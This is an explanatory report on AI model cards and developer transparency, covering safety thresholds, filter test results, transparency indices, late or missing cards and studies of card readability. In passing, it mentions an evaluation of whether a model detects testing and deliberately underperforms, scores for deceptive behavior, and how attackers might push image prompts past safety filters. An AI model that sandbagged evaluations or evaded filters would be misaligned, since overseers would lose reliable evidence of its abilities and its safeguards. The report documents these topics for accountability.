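The biggest gain is that developers now test for severe dangers and explain why they released the model anyway. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The model passed the lower threshold because it can help with known weapons. The higher threshold is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached it. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

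Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with the developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. Such reasoning was unnecessary in a smile detector's model card, but for a model that can help make weapons, it lets outsiders challenge a specific claim, for instance by asking how Anthropic knows that the model can't replace an expert.

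Developers also test their safeguards separately from the model and publish the counts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, such as sexual or violent ones. In the standard mode, 685 of the 3,112 pictures broke the rules, and the filters caught 658 of those. In the thinking mode, where the model reasons before it draws, 464 of 6,944 pictures broke the rules, and the filters caught 406. After filtering, about 99% of the results were safe in both modes.

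The two modes reach that figure differently. The filters missed 3.9% of the forbidden pictures in the standard mode and 12.5% in the thinking mode. The thinking mode is safe mainly because it seldom draws such pictures. OpenAI published the counts needed to estimate what would happen if an attacker got the thinking mode to draw them as often as the standard mode does. If the filters still missed 12.5%, nearly 3% of all the pictures would be forbidden ones that got through, against 0.8% in OpenAI's test. The real figure might be lower, because the forbidden pictures that the thinking mode still produces may be unusually hard to catch.

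The same card has no section on intended use, training data or results for different groups of people. The last omission is odd for an image generator. In its 2022 document on DALL·E 2, OpenAI discussed the model's tendency to show people in certain jobs as mostly one sex.

Results broken down by group have mostly disappeared from the cards for general-purpose models, as have narrow intended uses. OpenAI can still produce such results when a model does one job, as it did in November 2026 for the classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Both are hard to write for a model with so many uses, but that only partly explains their disappearance, because a developer could still test a chatbot's medical answers in several dialects.

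Developers know what data they trained on, so they could describe it in detail. Meta gave percentages for each source of the first LLaMA's data in 2023. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, has one sentence listing information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers, which would describe nearly every large language model. Companies have commercial reasons for being brief, and probably legal ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic settled Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit about copyrighted books, for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources could help future plaintiffs.

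### Five current documents

The table below compares one 2026 document from each of five developers. The documents include OpenAI's Images 2.0 card, Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) is a launch post that takes three minutes to read, so it is much less detailed than the others.

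| Developer | Date | Intended use | Tests for severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 1, 2026, in the week of release | General use for Fable, vetted customers for Mythos, and a separate policy on prohibited uses | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment |
| OpenAI | April 21, 2026 | No section | Biological and chemical weapons |
| Google | October 2026, with no day on the cover | A trusted-access program for some users | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks |
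| Meta | September 2, 2026, the day of release | Coding and agentic tasks, in which the model acts on its own | More safety testing to come before the highest reasoning mode goes live |
| SpaceXAI | August 12, 2026, the day of release | Coding, engineering and office work, but no high-stakes decisions without human oversight | Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry |

OpenAI did not test Images 2.0's ability to carry out cyberattacks or improve AI systems, reasoning that an image model can't write and run code. Its card for the language models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol has a much wider scope. The section list in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes biological threats, cyber threats, AI self-improvement and OpenAI's use of the models inside the company.

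Results for different groups of people are scarce. SpaceXAI lists 39 tests in the Grok 4.6 card, and none of their titles mentions groups. Anthropic tests for bias in its standard safety evaluations, but that is not the same as reporting performance by group.

Developers differ most in the capability benchmarks they report. OpenAI reports none for Images 2.0. Meta compares Muse Spark 1.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on agentic tasks, coding, following instructions and handling long texts. SpaceXAI devotes 21 of its 39 tests to capabilities. It says the card's main purpose is to detail what Grok 4.6 can do, to indicate where the model is most useful. In the same sentence of the previous version's card, SpaceXAI defined capabilities as "the strengths and limitations", but it left that phrase out of the new card.

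Even so, SpaceXAI published some results that were unfavorable to Grok. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming jobs, Grok 4.6 completed 31.9% of the tasks, compared with 50.0% for Opus 5. On a benchmark of legal work, Grok scored highest of the five models listed, but with only 15.8%. That low score is more relevant than the ranking to the card's warning about unsupervised decisions in law.

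Outside testers do different work for each company. METR examined how much Anthropic's model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Google's report has a general section on outside testing, another on outside testing for weapons risks, and a third on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested and does badly on purpose. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check whether pictures from Images 2.0, such as infographics, could help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert thought they could in a few cases, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology.

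Outside companies ran most of the capability benchmarks in SpaceXAI's card, and many had also created the tests they ran. This makes it harder for SpaceXAI to choose a favorable setting, but the outside companies aren't always independent. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, collaborated on Grok 4.6, and data from its product went into the training. Cursor also ran CursorBench, on which Grok 4.6 scored higher than every other model tested. SpaceXAI discloses both the collaboration and the source of the score, but readers have to connect the two themselves.

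All these documents go out of date quickly. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) counted new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in a single week of September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* appeared on July 9, less than eight weeks before version 1.3. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) came 40 days after the Grok 4.6 launch and announced a new, larger base model. A company that spent two months deciding which model to buy could easily finish with the card for one that was no longer the latest.

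### Why page counts mislead

A July 2026 comparison listed 319 pages for the Claude Fable 5 card, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. These figures don't show how open each company is relative to the others, because they don't measure the same thing. Google published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on severe risks, so its total depends on which documents are counted. OpenAI now publishes cards such as the one for Images 2.0 as web pages, whose page counts depend on print settings.

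Page counts also depend on layout. The Grok 4.6 card runs to about 40 pages, but many of them hold one bar chart and a short paragraph. Word counts are a little better, but words can be filler too. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns developers' documents into trading cards, lists 28,000 words for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, who reads these cards closely, writes that much of the material has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect, and he tries to skip it.

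A long card can also omit a fact the reader needs. OpenAI tested the Images 2.0 filter for biological threats on 772 pictures, but in the card it wrote only that the filter's accuracy was comparable to that of its text filters. Giving the figure would have taken one more sentence. Listing the questions a card should answer and counting how many it does answer is more informative than measuring its length.

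### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers' transparency with 100 questions, called indicators, worth one point each. A foundation model is a large model that other products are built on. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a good answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the tests run on it. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

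Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), the research center that hosts the results, seven companies wrote their own reports on a flagship model. The team wrote the other six from public information. The team found AI agents helpful in searching for this information, but people reviewed everything the agents retrieved.

Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* applies strict scoring rules. One indicator asks for the five largest sources of data from the company's own users that went into training. The report cites a passage in which xAI tells users that they might provide personal information in prompts, files and other content. It gives xAI a zero on this indicator because the passage shows that the company collects such material but does not list the sources used in training.

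The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and answered six questions that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. The companies fall into three groups:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
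| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They were more open about tests, but rarely gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its benchmarks.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Some of the fall must come from the questions, because Wan and colleagues rewrote them for 2025 and added harder ones about data. The set of companies also changed. But some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the companies scored in both years, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, compared with 6 for Google, 5 for Anthropic and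 2 for Amazon. All six faced the same new questions, so the questions probably don't explain such different results.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. The scores are consistent with this, but it is a guess about motives, and other explanations also fit. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments ask questions that a ChatGPT subscriber would not. IBM also has less to lose by describing how it built its Granite models, since few rivals are trying to copy them.

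Effort explains some of the differences in scores. The top three companies wrote their own reports, while the Index team had to write the reports for the bottom three. A company that writes its own report can use it to publish facts for the first time, and in 2024 companies did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. But writing a report can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI submitted one and Anthropic did not, yet Anthropic earned points that OpenAI didn't, along with all but two of the points that OpenAI did. Those two were for a public reward program for finding flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

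### Why the AI Transparency Atlas ranks xAI near the top

Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models in the same year. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored under 60%. xAI's high score contrasts sharply with its low score in the Index. Both projects measure how much companies disclose, but they differ in what they count, where they look, who does the scoring and which models they cover.

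The Atlas and the Index differ greatly in what they count. The Atlas gives 25 points for safety tests, 20 for critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and 4 for measures against risk. Those subjects make up 49 of its 100 points, but only 10 of the Index's indicators on the model cover them. A developer that disclosed nothing about its training data, hardware, software or energy use would lose 20 points in the Atlas, while one that disclosed nothing about what went into its model would lose 34 in the Index. It could lose many more in the Index over users, government contracts and protection for whistleblowers, which the Atlas does not cover. As Mamirov and colleagues noted, xAI wrote mainly about refusals, attacks and dangerous uses, where the Atlas offers the most points.

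The Atlas also relies on a cheaper method. For each item, a search engine collects public documents, and three language models label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent by majority vote. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, whereas the Index took its team a year. Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking the labels against human judgments, so it's unclear how often the language models agree on a wrong answer. The paper describes 23 subsections, but its scoring table lists 36 items.

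Timing probably also helped xAI. The Index scored Grok 3, which came out before xAI began publishing model cards. Mamirov and colleagues worked later and cite the Grok 4.1 card of November 2025. Some of the gap between 14 and 80 may therefore be real improvement.

The Index is the better guide to a company's overall openness because its rules are stricter and people checked the evidence. The Atlas is more useful for finding gaps in safety documentation across many models. In the Atlas, 50 models lost 148 points on deceptive behavior, 124 on invented facts and 116 on child safety, out of a possible 200 for each item (4 per model). Neither project measures whether a company's statements are true or its models are safe.

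Mamirov and colleagues also studied 100 cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about use. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety tests and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses, often superficially. They propose a common core of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields, so that sections such as "intended use" would have the same label on every card. They acknowledge that developers could still improve the sections that earn the most points in the scoring system and neglect the rest.

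### Late and missing cards

Developers release many models without publishing safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report on a count by SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and only nine of those had results by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

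The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, so the count covers only published results. It also starts in 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety results for language models. A company that releases one model in ten sizes may add ten to the total, although one set of tests might reasonably cover several of them. Without a count of American releases under the same rules, the 3.6% can't show how far Chinese companies lag behind American ones. It does show that anyone choosing one of these models will usually have to run the safety tests themselves.

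American developers have also left gaps, even after promising not to. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made a voluntary commitment to the White House to publish reports on all significant new models more powerful than the best then available. The reports were to cover safety tests, limitations, appropriate uses and effects on fairness and bias. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, this time including xAI, promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where disclosure would increase the risk or reveal too much of commercial value. Neither set of commitments included a deadline for publishing a card.

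Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, saying that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. It published a short card in mid-April and a technical report on the whole model family in June. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honoring them. Calling the release experimental is a weak defense. Google was warning users to expect faults, but it had already let anyone use the model without a card describing those faults.

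OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed at programmers, on April 14, 2025. The company said GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model, although it published some safety results a month later. This argument is better but incomplete. As with Gemini 2.5 Flash, tests for severe dangers on a stronger model can stand in for tests on a weaker one. But a software company building on GPT-4.1 still needed to know what the model was for and where it failed.

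xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published its card on August 20, six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the launch in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That may well have been true, but until August nobody outside xAI could look at the results. Outsiders face the same problem with the 813 Chinese releases.

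Critics could quote the commitments, but the companies decided for themselves which models were significant and what counted as a release. The law now governs some of these choices. Mamirov and colleagues explain the rest without assuming bad faith. A good card needs engineers, safety researchers and communications staff to work together, and a company in a hurry to launch tends to treat the document as secondary.

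It can be hard to establish whether a card was late. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) announced the model on August 12, 2026. The news site Forkast, covering the release, complained that there was still no formal model card and called this a material risk for developers building autonomous software. Yet the card's cover is dated August 12. Forkast may have missed it, or SpaceXAI may have put it online after the announcement. The cover date doesn't show when the card went online, so model developers would do well to link the card from the launch page and record when they posted it.

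Publishing quickly can also lead to errors. On August 17, five days after the date on the card's cover, SpaceXAI corrected the Grok 4.6 results on four tests, including one on self-harm. It listed the corrections at the front of the card so that readers of the first version could see what had changed. Meta instead staggered the release of Muse Spark 1.3 in September. It released the reasoning modes that its earlier models already had and held back the most powerful mode until it had finished more safety tests.

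## Technical detail and readability: who writes cards and who can use them

Readers need different things from a model card, and a card is little help to those who can't follow it. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident in which a speech-to-text model invented violent language, particularly during long pauses. Suppose a television station uses such a model for subtitles. Its engineer needs test details, such as how long the pauses were and how often the fault appeared. Its buyer needs to know whether the model can subtitle interviews without an editor checking the text. An interview guest whose subtitles contain a threat they never made needs to know that the model invents language, and whom to ask for a correction.

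There is a good argument that no single document can serve all three readers. The guest would give up at the first paragraph if it used the engineer's terms, and anything added for one reader is more for the others to skip. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten specialists in machine learning, language processing and ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without technical training would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. One called it "fantastic for an engineer" but wasn't sure what the engineer's client needed.

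Another of the ten insisted that cards must stay standardized. This is a serious objection to writing a separate document for each reader, because the versions could become inconsistent and a buyer could not check the sales version against the technical one. A layered card avoids this problem by recording each fact once and showing different readers different amounts of detail, although it can only show facts that somebody has written down.

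### What authors write down

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined every model on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. A program searched each card for keywords that identify a section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. The researchers then grouped the sentences in four of the sections by topic. This method can't determine whether a section's contents are true, and it may miss a limitation described in unusual words.

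| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Card authors mostly filled in the information they already had. Anyone who has trained a model has the settings in a file, but has to investigate the model's limitations. Software wrote most of the environmental sections, as 542 of the 639 matched the templates of two tools that build a model and draft part of its card. The share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

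Of the limitations sections, 30.1% discussed flaws in the data and 27.2% discussed flaws in the model. Disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not for production use, appeared in 11.6% of these sections, or about 2% of all cards. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections had a disclaimer. A disclaimer warns buyers to be careful but doesn't give engineers details of what will break. Some cards were more helpful, for example by warning that a summarizing model may ignore text after the first 1,024 tokens.

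Most sections on use described what the model was for, but only 8.1% mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses. The evaluation sections tended to report averages over the whole test set.

### Whether a card attracts users

Models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads in the 2022 data. Cards may attract users, but developers who make good models may also be more likely to write cards. Liang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with an experiment. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long.

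The researchers added the cards in two batches, in consecutive weeks of November 2022. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after its card was added, and used 92 similar models without new cards to account for changes that affected all models. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, they rose by 29.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%.

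The experiment gives weak evidence that cards raise downloads, because it included so few models. In a batch of 16, two models whose downloads tripled for unrelated reasons would raise the average by 25 points. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. They also call for larger randomized studies.

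Downloads are also an odd measure of a card's success, because a card succeeds when a hospital reads it and decides not to download an unsuitable model.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, followed up with a study of 66,909 models, using data from February 2026. They compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, by downloads and separately by likes. Popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to research papers and to GitHub. A developer may improve a card once people start using the model, so the comparison doesn't show that longer cards make models popular. Code examples and links also mainly help engineers. None of the study's 31 measures records whether a card states the model's limitations, so the study can't show whether stating them drives users away.

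### Later counts

Later counts don't show that authors have become more willing to write about limitations. In July 2024 Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 Hugging Face cards and found that 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had copied the text from a pool of 2,672 cards. Copying can be legitimate, since a retrained model often inherits the original's biases, but the copied text can't describe what the retraining changed.

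In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to extract documentation for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found documented limitations for 16.74% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. The three studies used different samples and methods, so the small differences between 17.4%, 14% and 16.74% mean little, but a large improvement since 2022 would probably have shown up.

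Checking cards by hand gives even lower figures. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that 96% of the cards inspected had nothing on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% named no out-of-scope use. It also found only a weak relationship between how complete a card was and how well the model performed, so a buyer can't treat a complete card as a sign of a good model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no card at all.

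The 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues sampled covered safety tests far more often. But they rarely covered safety, bias or limitations in depth, and over 80% contained nothing on interpretability (how far people can explain the model's answers).

### Why authors leave sections empty

Sixteen developers who helped Rao and colleagues design a better risk report said that they usually concentrate on the technical parts of a card and often overlook the risks. They found examples of risks enlightening, which suggests that many had not known what to write. Liang and colleagues cite user interviews in which Hugging Face found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

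Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, also point to the pressure to reach the market quickly and the distance between the data scientists who build a model and the teams that use it. They argue that data scientists should not write the card alone. This fits the subtitling example, because an engineer who never meets a television producer is unlikely to think of testing long pauses.

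Bhat and colleagues first audited 132 model documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, checking each for 22 kinds of information. Only four kinds appeared in more than half of the documents. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, and under 10% described a process for dealing with ethical problems or gave any measurements. One company's only statement about bias was that it had tried to avoid it by leaving out demographic data.

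Nvidia's card for a model that detects people was one of the good ones. It warned that the model might miss anything smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden, which are limits an engineer can test and a buyer can understand.

### DocML

Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, a tool that shows the card beside the code while a data scientist is working on the model. It runs in a computational notebook, a document that mixes code, results and notes. DocML displays the standard sections, explains each one when the user points at it, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections before the user exports the card. It also links each section to the code it describes, so that someone who changes the code can find the text to update.

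Sixteen data scientists took part in a test, eight with DocML and eight without. All had heard about the model card format beforehand. Each received a notebook with a poor model card that contradicted it in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card to match.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. One wrote about the sensitive data the model used and how it might affect two groups of people. The other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity.

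The result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If DocML made no difference, three such people would all fall into the same group of eight about one time in five. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. That person had been sent a tutorial about the tool, so a reminder of the sections may have been enough.

The links between card and code made the work easier. Six people without DocML struggled to find the code that a section described, while seven of the eight with it used its navigation bar. But the cards did not become more accurate. Each group had 24 contradictions to fix, and the people with DocML fixed 9, while those without it fixed 10. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the test was short and artificial. It can't show whether people would keep reading the prompts after a month, and it didn't measure whether anyone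 found the resulting cards more useful.

### What readers understood

Crisan and colleagues asked 20 analysts to read a standard card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative, which is about as simple as a language model gets. All of the analysts used machine learning at work, but none had a degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Half rarely or never wrote code.

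Almost half of the analysts could not say correctly what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, and one mistook the name of the training dataset for the name of the model. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure of their answer. Some of the confusion arose because the model is a retrained version of another one, so readers had to combine information from two cards. Analysts who regularly wrote code gave much the same responses as those who didn't.

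The researchers then showed them an interactive card, designed after the interviews with the ten specialists. It began with a short bulleted summary, and readers could click to see technical details. They could also type in their own sentences, dispute the model's answers, upload their own data and see results for particular groups, with a warning if a group was small. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four thought it held too much at once.

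The study's design favored the interactive card, because everyone saw it second, after spending time on the standard card and watching a demonstration. Crisan and colleagues didn't give the interactive card alone to a separate group and ask what the model did. The study is therefore much better evidence of the standard card's problems than of how well the interactive card works. Several of the improvements also don't require interactivity. Any author can put "this model labels sentences as positive or negative" in the first line, where it would reach readers like the analyst who said they would lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds.

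The interactive card was least helpful for thinking about harm. It included sample sentences about sensitive characteristics, but only four analysts thought these features could start a discussion of ethics. One analyst asked how they should know which uses were unintended. Another had understood "bias" to mean a technical fault in training, unrelated to discrimination. An author who writes only "the model may be biased" could therefore mislead even readers who work with data every day.

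### What readers decided

Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, which drafts the risk section of a model card for the author. It finds cards of similar models and reports of real incidents involving the same kind of task. A language model then adapts the risks to the new model, links them to possible uses and suggests remedies. Risks that affect more uses, or that have already caused harm, come first.

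The researchers tested the search step by giving RiskRAG only the descriptions of popular models. When it drew on ten similar cards for each model, it recovered about 75% of the risks that the developers had listed, but only about one in five of its suggestions matched a listed risk. Some of the unmatched suggestions were valid risks that the developers had left out. The full system also makes mistakes, so an author still has to check the draft. In one case, it listed misleading images as a possible risk of a model that can't create images.

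Fifty developers compared RiskRAG's report with the risk sections of a real model card while writing to a manager for permission to use a chatbot in hiring, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report. They rated it higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 out of 5, against 3.40 for the card) and for offering clear remedies (4.08 against 3.08). It also scored higher for being easy to understand and relevant to the task, but those differences were too small to rule out chance.

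A second study tested the decisions of 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 people in media and other creative jobs. They chose between two models for describing photographs or transcribing speech, then read about a real incident and the risk report for each model, and could change their minds. Each person did this once with RiskRAG and once with ordinary cards. Three of the researchers scored people's explanations for their final choices.

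Developers and designers gave better explanations after reading RiskRAG's reports. The media group also improved, but the difference could be due to chance. Developers switched models in 82% of cases with RiskRAG and 76% with the ordinary cards, while designers switched in 70% of cases with RiskRAG and 62% with the ordinary cards. Since most people switched with either format, the incident they had just read about may have mattered more than the format.

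Developers and media workers also became less confident in their choices after reading, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign of more careful thinking. That is plausible, but confidence did not fall significantly more with RiskRAG than with the ordinary cards. The study shows that people argued more carefully, but it could not test whether they chose better, because the researchers had deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer. It also did not follow anyone who went on to use a model.

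Neither Crisan's team nor Rao's chose participants for having been harmed by a model, so the studies don't show whether the guest with the false subtitles could use any of these cards. Better writing would help the guest only partly, because the developer can warn that the model invents text during pauses, but only the television station knows who corrects its subtitles and how quickly. Information about how to object has to come from whoever uses the model, however many layers the developer's card has.

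### Cards for machines

A machine-readable card stores facts in labeled fields that software can search and compare. Software could also turn one record into a table of settings for an engineer and a sentence about the license for a buyer. Erfan and colleagues studied such records, called AI bills of materials, which list a model's name, license, datasets and outside links in a standard format and also have fields for its limitations and intended use.

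All the records had every required field, but most listed no limitations. The required fields cover only what is needed to identify a model, so a company that checked only for these fields would learn almost nothing about whether the model was safe to use. Some of the gaps may come from the extraction software, which can miss a limitation in the middle of a paragraph.

Software is very good at finding missing information. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer*, the live website of the Evaluation Cards project, now flags at least one missing test setting in 78% of results, so an engineer can see what to ask for. But software can't supply what's missing, as *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* points out about automatic summaries of model cards.

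Structured fields also suit some facts better than others. A field can hold a temperature setting, but someone has to notice that a model invents threats when a speaker pauses, then describe the problem in a sentence. Machine-readable records therefore work best as a base from which people write for particular readers.

### Trading cards

Cards for the most capable models give readers too much text. Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards, which would take around 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. In September 2026 they tried to fit the most useful parts of each onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. The Free Systems website now has 28 of these smaller cards, covering models from nine developers.

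The card for GPT-6 Astra has a picture, a capability score of 99 and three labels (reasoning, mathematics and agentic). As in the game, it also has a special "ability", called "Beyond the Ceiling". A short text says that advanced mathematics and learning unfamiliar games were the standout results, and that tests of business processes "still leave substantial work unfinished". The benchmark scores below the text include 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, and each has a short note on what the benchmark measures.

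The format lets a reader filter the cards by developer, compare two models, and learn in seconds what each is known for. Astra's card does well where the standard card failed Crisan's analysts, because its labels and short text tell a reader what the model is good at. The remark about unfinished business work is also more useful to most buyers than the mathematics score.

A card this small leaves out the test conditions first. The line under Astra's 99.9, for example, omits OpenAI's use of its own harness. Scores from tests run under different conditions look more comparable on matching cards than they do in the original documents, where a footnote might explain the difference.

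A single capability score leaves out even more. A model could score 99 because it is good at mathematics and still be a poor choice for subtitles, and a buyer who ranked models by that score would not see this. The trading cards are a good way to choose which system cards to read, as long as the buyer goes on to read them.

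## The security cost of disclosure

A very short summary of a model leaves out test conditions because there is no room for them. Developers of the most capable models also leave out information deliberately, often citing security as the reason. Some of these omissions protect the public and others protect the company, but readers can't tell which from the omission alone.

### Reasons for withholding

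Developers have seven main reasons for keeping something out of a card:

- Information hazards are true facts whose spread could help someone cause harm, such as a correct answer to a test question about producing a dangerous virus.
- Unpatched flaws are weaknesses in software that attackers could exploit until somebody repairs them. Testers may find thousands of them while testing a model that is good at hacking.
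- Details of safeguards include the score at which a filter blocks a request and the prompts that have got past it.
- Test questions lose their value if they leak into training data, because a later model may simply remember the answers.
- Details of how a company guards its model's weights (the trained parameters) could help a thief, who could then run the model without its safeguards.
- Personal data could identify people who appear in the training or test material.
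- Trade secrets, such as an efficient training method, would help competitors.

Withholding details about hazards, flaws, safeguards and the protection of the weights is a matter of public safety. Hiding test questions mainly keeps the results valid, and *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping test material secure so that developers can't game the tests. Personal data is a matter of privacy, and a developer can usually describe a dataset without exposing anyone in it. Trade secrets protect a company's income. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues accepted trade secrecy as a reason for omissions, but a regulator may give it much less weight than the risk of an epidemic.

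The categories overlap. A new training method is a trade secret, but it could also be a hazard if it let a reckless company build an equally dangerous model.

### Four premises

The safety case for withholding a detail rests on four premises:

1. Attackers don't have the detail and can't easily get it elsewhere.
2. The detail would remove a real obstacle to causing harm.
3. Defenders would gain less from it than attackers would.
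4. Silence will keep it secret for long enough to matter.

Withholding a fact from a model card does little for security if attackers already know it, and it can make everyone less safe if defenders need it.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides the most useful tools for testing these premises. The paper is about publishing AI research in general and followed a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version because it feared a flood of fake news and fake reviews, then released the model in stages.

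Whether a detail is new depends on who the attackers are. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. A government laboratory may not need the help, and an amateur may not be able to use it. Developers should therefore consider the whole range of possible attackers, because a detail that a foreign intelligence service could work out for itself may still help a less capable group.

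Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, since nobody would ever hold back if every laboratory reasoned that way. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This makes sense for results that several laboratories are about to reach, but it is less convincing for facts already in textbooks, because restraint cannot make those secret again.

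A published detail helps an attacker only if the attacker can use it. Working attack code may be all an unskilled person needs, while a general research finding may be useless without money, equipment and years of training. Information meant for defense can also help attackers. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for those articles. Once the detector had filtered out the articles it recognized, the rest were harder to detect unless the researchers trained it on many articles like them. A developer that published exactly how its filter works would similarly let attackers select what gets through.

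How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether a remedy exists and how quickly it can spread. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Telling the public about the trick helps a little, but people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognize each other.

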